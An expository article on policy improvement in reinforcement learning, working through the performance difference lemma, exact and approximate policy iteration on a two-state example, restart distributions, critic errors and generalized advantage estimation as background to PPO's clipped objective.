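# Policy improvement with function approximation and PPO's clipped objective

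## Exact policy improvement in a small decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The program's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many algorithms improve the policy in rounds. In each round, they collect experience with the current policy, use that experience to work out a better one, and start the next round with the better policy.

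Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of these algorithms. *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, Jamieson's lecture slides from the University of Washington, lists it among the methods used in most "deep" reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. Its best-known feature is a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to move a new policy far from the previous one.

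No such caution is necessary when there are few states and the exact consequences of every action are known. The right way to improve a policy is then simply to go through the states one at a time and, in each, switch to whichever action does best. This procedure, called policy iteration, never makes the policy worse. The proof takes a few lines and relies on an identity that is also the starting point for deriving PPO.

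### The problem and its return

The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each time step $t$ the program is in a *state* $s_t$, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action* $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives another example, a conversational agent whose state is the transcript so far and whose action is its next statement. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action $a$ in every state $s$.

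The example problem has two states, with two actions in each. An episode (one complete run) starts in state 1. In state 1, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of +1, and action 2 leads to state 2 with no reward. In state 2, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of +4, and action 2 ends it with a reward of −4. The initial policy, called the *old policy*, takes action 1 with probability 0.7 in both states.

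The *return* of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. In a problem that never ends, a discount below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite. The two-state problem ends after at most two actions, so it needs no discounting, and all the numbers below use $\gamma = 1$.

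### Values and advantages

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced PPO's forerunner TRPO, build on three standard quantities. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l\, r(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses all the later ones:

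$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

where the average runs over the states $s_{t+1}$ to which the action can lead. The *advantage* is the action value minus the value of the state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that taking an action only once, and then returning to the policy, gives a higher expected return than following the policy from the start. The advantage of an action in state 1 is therefore calculated assuming the old policy's behaviour in state 2, including any mistakes.

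In the two-state problem, one can compute all of these by working backward from state 2, whose value is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (-4) = 1.6$. In state 1, action 1 has value 1 and action 2 has the value of state 2, so the value of state 1 is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.6 = 1.18$. Every episode starts in state 1, so the old policy's return is also 1.18. Subtracting each state's value from its action values gives the advantages.

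| State | Action | What happens | Old probability | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value 1.18) | 1 | ends, reward 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | goes to state 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | +0.42 |
| 2 (value 1.6) | 1 | ends, reward +4 | 0.7 | 4 | +2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | ends, reward −4 | 0.3 | −4 | −5.6 |

The advantages in each state average to zero when weighted by the old policy's action probabilities: $0.7 \times (-0.18) + 0.3 \times 0.42 = 0$ and $0.7 \times 2.4 + 0.3 \times (-5.6) = 0$. This holds for any policy in any state, because a state's value is by definition the average of its action values under that policy.

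### The performance difference lemma

Advantages describe single deviations from the old policy. To learn what a whole new policy earns, one also has to know how often it gets into each state. The *visitation frequency* of a state is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

that is, the probability of starting in $s$, plus $\gamma$ times the probability of being there one step later, and so on. Without a discount it is simply the expected number of visits per episode. The old policy is in state 1 once per episode and reaches state 2 in three episodes out of ten, so its visitation frequencies are 1 and 0.3.

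These numbers need not add up to 1. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to get a probability distribution, so their formulas contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Schulman and colleagues leave the frequencies unscaled, which suits a problem without a discount, where $1-\gamma$ is zero.

Now take any new policy $\pi'$. Its *expected advantage* at a state is the average of the old policy's advantages there, with the new policy's probabilities as the weights:

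$$\bar{A}(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford prove and Schulman and colleagues take over from them, connects this quantity to the return:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s)\, \bar{A}(s)$$

The new policy's return minus the old one's equals the sum, over all states, of the new policy's visitation frequency times the expected advantage. This equation is exact however different the two policies are.

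The derivation is short. The advantage of an action is what it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state it started from:

$$A_\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)\right]$$

Let the new policy run, and add up these terms along its path, multiplying the one at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The value of each later state then enters twice with the same factor: with a plus sign as the state where one step ends, and with a minus sign as the state where the next step begins. All of these cancel. What remains is the sum of the rewards, minus the old policy's value of the initial state:

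$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s_0)\right] = J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

The last equality holds because both policies start from the same initial states. Grouping the terms of the sum on the left by state instead of by time step gives the lemma.

A single path shows the cancellation. Suppose a new policy takes action 2 in state 1 and then action 1 in state 2. The two advantages are $(0 + 1.6 - 1.18)$ and $(4 + 0 - 1.6)$. When they are added, the 1.6 cancels, leaving $4 - 1.18 = 2.82$, which is the reward on this path minus the old return.

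If the new policy differs from the old one only in state 2, where it now always takes action 1, the expected advantage is 0 in state 1 and 2.4 in state 2. The policy still reaches state 2 in only three episodes out of ten, so the gain is $0.3 \times 2.4 = 0.72$ and the return rises to 1.90. If it differs only in state 1, where it now always takes action 2, the gain is 0.42 and the return is 1.60. Making both changes raises the return by 2.82, more than the 1.14 obtained by adding the separate gains, because the change in state 1 sends every episode to state 2, where the policy now takes the better action.

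The lecture notes *MDP Planning* compare the lemma to a Taylor expansion (the approximation of a function from its slope at one point) with no remainder. Jamieson points out that this exact formula uses the new policy's visitation frequencies, which nobody can observe before adopting that policy. The surrogate objective behind TRPO and PPO uses the old policy's frequencies instead.

### Why exact policy iteration cannot lose

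If the expected advantage is zero or more in every state, the new policy earns at least as much as the old one, whatever its visitation frequencies are. Those frequencies are never negative, so every term of the sum is zero or more. Schulman and colleagues derive this guarantee directly from the lemma.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a new policy always chooses action 2 in state 1 but is slightly worse than the old policy in state 2, where it takes action 1 with probability 0.68. The expected advantage in state 2 is $0.68 \times 2.4 - 0.32 \times 5.6 = -0.16$, yet the policy still gains $0.42 - 0.16 = 0.26$ overall. If the probability of action 1 in state 2 is 0.6 instead, the expected advantage there is −0.8 and the policy loses 0.38 overall. If any state has a negative expected advantage, whether the new policy is an improvement depends on how often it visits that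 state and what it gains elsewhere.

Exact policy iteration rules such states out by construction. Each round of it, as *Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, consists of two steps:

1. *Policy evaluation*: compute the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ for every state and every action.
2. *Policy improvement*: in every state, give probability 1 to the action with the highest action value.

Within a state, the action value and the advantage differ only by the constant $V_\pi(s)$, so the improvement step picks the action with the highest advantage separately in each state. This is the *per-state greedy update*. The old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, so the highest advantage is at least zero. The greedy policy's expected advantage is therefore nonnegative in every state, as the guarantee requires.

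In the two-state problem the greedy update picks action 2 in state 1, with an advantage of +0.42, and action 1 in state 2, with an advantage of +2.4. The new policy passes through both states in every episode, so both visitation frequencies are 1, and its return is

$$1.18 + 1 \times 0.42 + 1 \times 2.4 = 4$$

One update raises the return from 1.18 to 4. No policy can do better, because each episode gives only one reward and the largest possible reward is 4. A second round of evaluation confirms this. Both states now have a value of 4, the policy's actions have an advantage of 0, and the alternatives have advantages of −3 in state 1 and −8 in state 2. No action has a positive advantage, so policy iteration stops.

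A single round was enough partly because of the old policy. Under that policy, going on to state 2 is worth more than the certain reward of 1 only if the probability of taking action 1 in state 2 is above 0.625. If the old policy had instead chosen each action with probability 0.5 in both states, state 2 would have had a value of 0. The first greedy update would then have corrected the choice in state 2 but chosen action 1 in state 1, for a return of 1. In the second round, state 2 would have been worth 4, so the update would have switched state 1 to action 2. The return would have risen from 0.5 to 1 and then to 4.

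This problem also can't take more than two rounds. *MDP Planning* shows that when an episode has at most $H$ steps, policy iteration with exact action values finds the best policy within $H$ rounds. Nothing follows the last decision, so the first round gets it right. The second round then evaluates the decision before it correctly, and so on back to the start. For discounted problems without a fixed end, *Reinforcement Learning* proves that the largest gap between the policy's action values and the best possible ones shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size in each round. It also gives a cruder bound: the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of policies that pick one fixed action in each state. That number is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is four for two actions and two states but grows exponentially with the number of states.

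### How far the update moved the policy

The greedy update is a large step, and there are two common ways to say how large. Both compare two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same set of actions. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must be shifted to turn one into the other. The update shifted 0.7 from action 1 to action 2 in state 1, and 0.3 from action 2 to action 1 in state 2. In their proofs, Schulman and colleagues also interpret the distance as the share of draws on which two policies choose different actions when they use the same random numbers in the way that makes them agree as often as possible.

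The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as actions that are common under $p$ become rare under $q$. The order of the distributions makes little difference for a modest change but a large one for the greedy update. When the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.028 with the old policy first and 0.026 with the new one first (in natural logarithms). For the greedy update in state 2, the divergence is $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36, with the new policy first, but it is infinite with the old policy first because the old policy sometimes takes action 2 and the greedy policy never does. TRPO limits the divergence with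 the old policy first, so no finite limit would permit the update that solved this problem in one step.

The jump was still safe, but only because a problem this small easily meets certain conditions. All the states could be listed, so the update could visit each one and leave none with a negative expected advantage. The advantages were also computed exactly, whereas estimates from samples can have the wrong sign and make a greedy update change the policy in the wrong direction. *MDP Planning* cites the loss of both conditions as reasons to look beyond policy iteration, since a large number of states cannot be enumerated and estimation error breaks the guarantee of steady improvement. The same notes add that one would then rather represent the policy as a neural network. Doing so removes the freedom to set each state's action separately, which the example also relied on. There, the greedy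 update made action 1 less likely in state 1 and more likely in state 2, and neither change interfered with the other.

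## When the states cannot be listed

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus the response so far, and its action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. No computer can list them all, so a training run only has data on the states its policy reaches.

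How much this matters depends on what the update does to the states that are missing from the data.

### Unvisited states in a table and in a network

Suppose the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, and the update changes only the entries for which it has data. In every other state the new policy is identical to the old one, so its expected advantage there is zero. The performance difference lemma weights each state's expected advantage by how often the new policy visits that state, so the unchanged states contribute nothing to the change in performance, even if the new policy visits them in every episode.

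That is why changing the policy only in state 1 of the two-state problem still raised the return to 1.60, even though the policy then entered state 2 every time and made the same mistakes there as before. Leaving the policy unchanged in state 2 does not lower the return, but it misses the further increase to 4.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update also changes the action probabilities in states outside the batch, and the data don't show whether those changes are good. In the two-state problem, an update that made action 2 certain in state 1 could also lower the probability of action 1 in state 2 to 0.6, which would produce the policy that lost 0.38. At the old visitation frequency of 0.3, the loss in state 2 would be only 0.24 per episode, less than the gain in state 1, so the update would look like an improvement.

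### Old data for a new policy

Whether an update improves the policy therefore depends on the states the new policy will visit, but the data come from the old policy. In the two-state problem, the exact greedy update raises the share of episodes that reach state 2 from 30 to 100 per cent, while a policy that always takes action 1 in state 1 never reaches state 2.

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The value estimates are best trained on the states that the next policy will visit, but the next policy doesn't exist until the estimates are ready. They add that a function approximator that fits its training data well is part of the problem, since it can be accurate on common states but far off on rare ones, which may become common after the update.

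The policy that never enters state 2 has a different problem. Its return is 1, and no later batch will contain evidence that a return of 4 is available. Kakade and Langford show how gradual learning can nearly get stuck in the same way. Their example has two states, $i$ and $j$, and a policy with separate parameters for each state. At first the program spends 80 per cent of its time in $i$ and 20 per cent in $j$. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest, makes the program more likely to stay in $i$, so it has less and less experience in $j$ to learn from. Its share of time in $j$ falls as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays at 1 for a long time.

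They calculated this in the limit of infinitely small steps, so smaller updates would not have helped. Small updates keep the old data relevant to the new policy, but they don't supply data on states that neither policy visits.

### Fifty states in a row

Kakade and Langford's other example, adapted from earlier work by Thrun, is a chain of $n$ states with the goal at the right-hand end. Each state has three actions, two of which move left and one right. If the policy chooses among them at random, the expected number of steps from the left end to the goal is

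$$3\,(2^n - n - 1)$$

This is 12 steps for three states, about 3,000 for ten and about 3 million for twenty. For 50 states it is on the order of $10^{15}$ steps, which would take about a century at a million steps per second. A policy that always moved right would need 49 steps.

Until the program reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Kakade and Langford point out that this is quite accurate about the gradient's size, which is tiny, but gives no information about which direction to change the policy. They also reject collecting data with another policy and reweighting it, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

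Their remedy is to assume a *restart distribution* $\mu$, chosen by the designer, from which the program can draw its starting state. If $\mu$ is uniform over the chain, about one restart in 50 begins right next to the goal, where a random action succeeds one time in three. The policy can learn what to do there, and then in the states further left. This assumption is weaker than knowing all the transition probabilities, but much stronger than having only a single, irreversible stream of experience, as a robot does when it can't put itself back where it was.

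Kakade and Langford also bound how far the final policy can be from an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Suppose that no policy has an average expected advantage above $\varepsilon$ over the states reached from the restarts. The shortfall in return from the real starting states, with returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$ as in their paper, is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

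where $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$. The ratio is large if the optimal policy often visits a state from which the restarts rarely begin. For a uniform $\mu$ it can't exceed the number of states, which is a useful limit for 50 states and a useless one for $10^{500}$. Nearly all restarts from uniformly random text would begin in gibberish. The restarts have to favour states that good policies visit, and Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge to choose them.

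Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call the largest value of $d_{\pi^*}(s)/\mu(s)$ the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. They prove that methods relying only on the gradient can't avoid depending on this coefficient, so poor coverage hurts them even when the gradients are exact. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient before each step, avoids this dependence if it has a full table and exact gradients. Their bound for approximate values and a restricted set of policies does include the coefficient.

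Good coverage isn't always enough either. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain-like problem with at most three actions per state and uniformly distributed starting states. Ordinary gradient ascent still takes exponentially long on this problem when the policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into probabilities.

### Restarting a text

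A language model is easy to restart from a chosen point, because any text can serve as the beginning of a response. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use this to recover states that a model no longer reaches. A model produces fewer kinds of partial solution as training makes it more certain, so they cut off responses from slightly earlier versions partway and have the current version continue them.

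On code generation, the score rose from 48.58 with ordinary training to 52.19. It reached only 50.20 when training also reinforced or discouraged the tokens in the old beginnings, so most of the benefit came from using the old text only as a starting state. The average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.30 to 51.16 for a model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 53.77 to 54.45 for a smaller one. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration once and acknowledge that gaps as small as the smaller model's may be due to chance.

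In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing the restart point in a failed solution. Restarting at a random step did about as well as GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Restarting just before the first mistake, which the model identified itself, gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six of ten for another.

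The choice of restart point also mattered within the second method. In an audit on coding problems, a stronger model judged whether each restart came before or after the real mistake. At least one of four new continuations succeeded in 28.7 per cent of cases when the restart came before the mistake, and in 16.3 per cent when it came after. These results fit the argument against uniform restarts, which is that in a space this large, access to more states helps mainly if a better action is available in them.

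### Collecting data where the next policy will go

Restarts need someone to choose the states. Sandhu and Parr let the learning process find them, by gathering data with a policy that gradually becomes the next one. Their justification starts from the performance difference lemma. Let $q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the old policy's action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$. The true advantage is then the estimated one plus an error:

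$$A_\pi(s,a) = \left[q(s,a) - V_\pi(s)\right] + \left[Q_\pi(s,a) - q(s,a)\right]$$

Let $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ be the average of the first bracket over the states and actions of the new policy, and let $\varepsilon(d_{\pi'})$ be the average absolute size of the second, where $d_{\pi'}$ is the new policy's distribution of states and actions. The lemma then gives

$$\frac{\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \varepsilon(d_{\pi'})}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\hat{\mathbb{A}} + \varepsilon(d_{\pi'})}{1-\gamma}$$

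An improvement is certain if the estimated gain exceeds the error on the states and actions of the *new* policy. Training reduces the error on a different distribution, that of the training data, which can be called $\mu$ here as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no estimate is off by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the two errors differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the distributions. Hence

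$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \varepsilon(\mu) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d_{\pi'}, \mu)\right)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term subtracts 20,000 times the distance. No return can exceed 100, so a distance of 0.005 makes this penalty as large as the largest possible return.

One way to make the distance small is to keep the new policy close to the old one, as Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration does. Sandhu and Parr change $\mu$ instead. Their method keeps a *target policy*, whose values it estimates, apart from a *behaviour policy*, which collects the data. Each round has four steps:

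1. Collect data with the behaviour policy.
2. Use the data to improve the value estimates for the target policy, correcting for the fact that another policy chose the actions.
3. Update the behaviour policy towards actions with high estimated advantages.
4. If the value estimates have settled down, or a maximum number of rounds has passed, make the behaviour policy the new target. Otherwise keep the target and repeat.

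In the two-state problem, the old policy would stay the target while the behaviour policy shifted towards action 2 in state 1. The share of episodes reaching state 2 would rise from 30 per cent towards 100, so data on state 2 would accumulate before the target policy depended on it. The target policy could then change in the same large step as in exact policy iteration.

Sandhu and Parr prove that this jump is an improvement, even if it moves the target policy a long way, provided that the estimated gain is large enough, the value error is small and the behaviour policy, which collects the data, has nearly stopped changing. The last condition is demanding. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires the behaviour policy's final update to shift at most 0.00005 of the probability in any state.

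### Four Rooms, Atari and simulated robots

Sandhu and Parr built the method into PPO and first tried it on Four Rooms, a small grid world where the program starts in the top left room and must reach a goal in the bottom right, with some moves going in a random direction. The first target, a random policy, seldom got near the goal, so it produced little data on the most valuable states. The modified algorithm kept that target for 30 rounds, and by the end the behaviour policy was visiting the area around the goal often enough for good value estimates.

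Ordinary PPO changed its policy immediately. Around round 50, its critic overestimated the value of squares along the left wall. By round 60 the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, so the agent stopped collecting the data that could have corrected the critic. Performance collapsed around round 80. PPO later recovered, but under its final policy the agent always headed for the upper route, even when a random move had put it closer to the lower one. The modified version found the optimal policy.

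However, the distance between successive data distributions was similar for the two algorithms. The result is therefore better evidence that evaluating one policy for longer helps than that a closer match between the data and the next policy helps.

The larger tests covered 16 Atari games, with five training runs each, and 12 simulated robot-control tasks, with twelve runs each. Neither variant used more experience than PPO. One changed the target at fixed intervals (every nine rounds on Atari and every eight in control), and the other changed it only after the value estimates settled.

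| Tests | When the target changes | Median score (PPO = 100) | Geometric mean score | Scored above PPO | KL change of target per update (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | fixed interval | 104.0 | 133.3 | 56% | 6.11 |
| Atari | estimates settle | 105.0 | 113.2 | 69% | 1.96 |
| Control | fixed interval | 97.4 | 93.4 | 42% | 14.89 |
| Control | estimates settle | 100.2 | 103.2 | 50% | 1.08 |

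On Atari, the variant that waited was significantly better than PPO on six games and significantly worse on none. Sandhu and Parr used a lenient threshold of $p = 0.1$, at which chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in 16 games, so six in the same direction is still good evidence of a benefit. The typical benefit is small, but a few games raise the mean, especially Asterix, where the fixed-interval variant scored 787 per cent of PPO's result. The target updates are also larger partly because each one can contain many rounds of changes to the behaviour policy, nine with the fixed interval and up to 33 in the variant that waited.

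On control tasks, the fixed-interval variant did somewhat worse than PPO, scoring 73 per cent of PPO's score on one walking task. The variant that waited roughly matched PPO, but it changed its target in about 97 per cent of rounds on nearly every task, so it was almost the same algorithm as PPO. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the correction in step 2 caused these results, because it multiplies by ratios of action probabilities, which vary greatly when a policy is nearly certain of its actions. They had to shorten the maximum wait from 32 rounds to 8 to get better results.

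Sandhu and Parr acknowledge several other limitations. The behaviour policy must still change in small steps, which PPO's clipping is meant to ensure. The proof assumes a bound on the value error that deep networks don't guarantee. The test for settled estimates is only a stand-in for accuracy, because a critic can stop changing while it is still wrong. The fixed interval, which ignores the test, improved results on most of the games where the method helped, contrary to their expectations.

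The method also has no special way to discover states. In the 50-state chain, a behaviour policy that started out random would take as long as any other to first reach the goal. Sandhu and Parr leave systematic exploration to future work.

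## When the advantage estimates are wrong

Even in states a policy visits, the data give only an estimate of each action's value. In the two-state problem, the old policy reaches state 2 in 30 per cent of episodes, so 30 episodes include about nine visits. Each visit ends with +4 or −4, and the average of those results is the estimate of the state's value.

The true value of state 2 is 1.6. The estimate is 1.33 if six of the nine visits end with +4, but only 0.44 if five do. The chance of five or fewer is about 27 per cent, and in those cases state 2 looks worse than the certain reward of 1. The greedy update then always picks action 1 in state 1, and the return drops from 1.18 to 1.00.

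The evidence for that switch is very weak. The outcome of a single visit to state 2 has a standard deviation of 3.67, so the average over nine visits has a standard error of 1.22, and the observed average of 0.44 is less than half a standard error below 1. The greedy update doesn't account for this uncertainty and switches completely whether the lead is 0.01 or 3. Separating 1.6 from 1 by two standard errors takes $(2 \times 3.67 / 0.6)^2 \approx 150$ visits, or about 500 episodes.

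In the other 73 per cent of cases the greedy update finds the best policy, so its average return is about 3.19, far above 1.18. But when the update fails, the policy stops collecting data on state 2, so the failure lasts.

### The largest of several estimates

Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0, and that each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is nearly always +1, because all ten are −1 only once in 1,024 times.

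This is *maximisation bias*. Taking the maximum favours actions whose errors are positive, because an action with a negative error is usually not the one selected. The bias also appears in the two-state problem, where the nine-visit estimate of state 2 averages 1.6, but the larger of that estimate and 1 averages 1.86.

The bias can also spread to earlier states. Q-learning, which learns action values directly, uses the highest estimate in the next state as part of its training target for the current one, so an overestimate in one state raises the estimates in the states leading to it. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, Double Q-learning, which keeps two independent critics and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. With the ten worthless actions, the second critic's estimate would average the correct value of 0,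 but the choice between them would be no better informed.

PPO raises the probability of sampled actions whose estimated advantages are positive, so overestimating an action's advantage pushes the policy towards that action, even though PPO doesn't take an explicit maximum over actions.

### What an error bound promises

There is a classical guarantee for greedy updates with an inexact critic, which Kakade and Langford use as the starting point for their own method. Suppose the critic's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value in every state, and the greedy policy $\pi'$ picks the action that looks best one step ahead. Then in every state

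$$V_{\pi'}(s) \;\ge\; V_\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The performance difference lemma gives a short proof. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, the critic's error shifts each action value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The estimate may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one, so the chosen action can be worse than the best by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The best action's advantage is at least zero, so the chosen action's advantage is at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$. The lemma weights these advantages by the discounted visitation frequencies, which add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the return falls by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

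At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible loss is $198\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.5 is half a per cent of the range but allows a loss of up to 99. A more accurate critic reduces the largest possible loss, but the right-hand side of the bound never exceeds the old value, so the bound never guarantees an improvement. The bound also depends on the largest error in any state, including states for which the critic had no data.

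The bound can also be much too pessimistic. An update goes wrong when the errors change the order of the actions. Bertsekas (2011) points out in *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* that adding the same constant to the value of every state doesn't change the next policy. A critic that overestimated every state by exactly 10 would therefore lead to the same greedy policy as a perfect one, although the bound would allow a loss of 1,980.

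### Policies that go round in circles

Policy iteration with an approximate critic can return to a policy it has left, which exact policy iteration can't do because every change is an improvement. Bertsekas explains this using the critic's weights. Evaluating a policy produces a set of weights, and some policy is greedy with respect to those weights. If that is the policy just evaluated, the process stops. Otherwise it moves to the greedy policy and repeats. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so without sampling noise the process eventually either stops or cycles.

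In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) construct small examples of both outcomes. An episode starts in state A, where the only choice is between left and right. Left leads through B and D, and right leads through C and E. Nothing is random, there is no discount, and the moves out of A bring no reward. The critic is too simple to tell all the states apart, so it assigns one shared value to B and E and another to C and D.

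| State | Position | True value | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | first on the left | 0 | E |
| D | second on the left | 1 | C |
| C | first on the right | 2 | D |
| E | second on the right | 3 | B |

Going right earns 2 and going left earns 0. Suppose the policy starts by going left. It visits only B and D, and the critic learns their values exactly, 0 and 1. But D shares its estimate with C, so going right seems to be worth 1, and the policy switches. The critic then learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, which also changes B's estimate to 3. Going left now looks better, so the policy switches back. Its return alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

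The result is worse if the left path's last two rewards are +1 and then −1, instead of −1 and then +1. The path still earns 0 in total, but D is now worth −1. A policy that goes left produces estimates of 0 for B and −1 for C, so it doesn't change. A policy that goes right produces estimates of 3 for B and 2 for C, so it switches to left. The process therefore ends at the worse policy from any starting point, including the best policy.

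In both versions, the critic's estimates are exact in the states the current policy visits. The errors are on the other path, whose value the greedy update uses in its comparison. Young and Sutton show that the same problems can arise with neural networks, whether or not the critic learns from its own estimates.

It is harder to say how much oscillation hurts performance in practice. In Tetris, an example Bertsekas discusses, approximate policy iteration averaged 3,000 to 6,000 points, while random search methods later reached 600,000 to 900,000. But a policy gradient method and a linear programming method scored in the same low range, so greedy updates can't fully explain the gap. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011) treats many greedy value methods as a limiting case of policy gradient methods, and derives an algorithm that can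 be set anywhere between the two.

### Building an advantage estimate

In Young and Sutton's example, a program that tried both directions and added up the rewards that followed would have got 0 and 2 and chosen correctly. The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is this sum, the *sampled return*, minus the critic's value $V(s_t)$ for the state. Errors in $V(s_t)$ do little harm, because they shift the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount. But the estimate is noisy, because every random event later in the episode affects the return. For action 2 in state 1 of the two-state problem, the true advantage is 0.42, but the return is either +4 or −4.

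*Bootstrapping* replaces all the rewards after the first with the critic's estimate of the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With an exact critic, the advantage estimate for action 2 is always $1.6 - 1.18 = 0.42$. If the critic instead gives state 2 a value of 0.44, every sample contains the same error, and collecting more samples won't remove it unless the critic improves.

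*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) lies between the two. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider estimates that use $k$ actual rewards before switching to the critic. They average these over all $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

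$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's later values cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving the sampled return minus $V(s_t)$.

The two-state problem illustrates the tradeoff in choosing $\lambda$. Suppose the critic gives state 2 a value of 0.44. In state 1, the true advantage of action 2 is 0.60 higher than that of action 1. GAE's estimate of this difference depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

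| $\lambda$ | Average estimated lead of action 2 | Standard deviation of one sample of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | 3.30 |
| 0.95 | +0.54 | 3.48 |
| 1 | +0.60 | 3.67 |

When $\lambda$ is below about 0.48, the advantage estimates would favour the wrong action even with unlimited data. Above that value, the average estimate has the right sign, but the noise is several times larger than the better action's lead.

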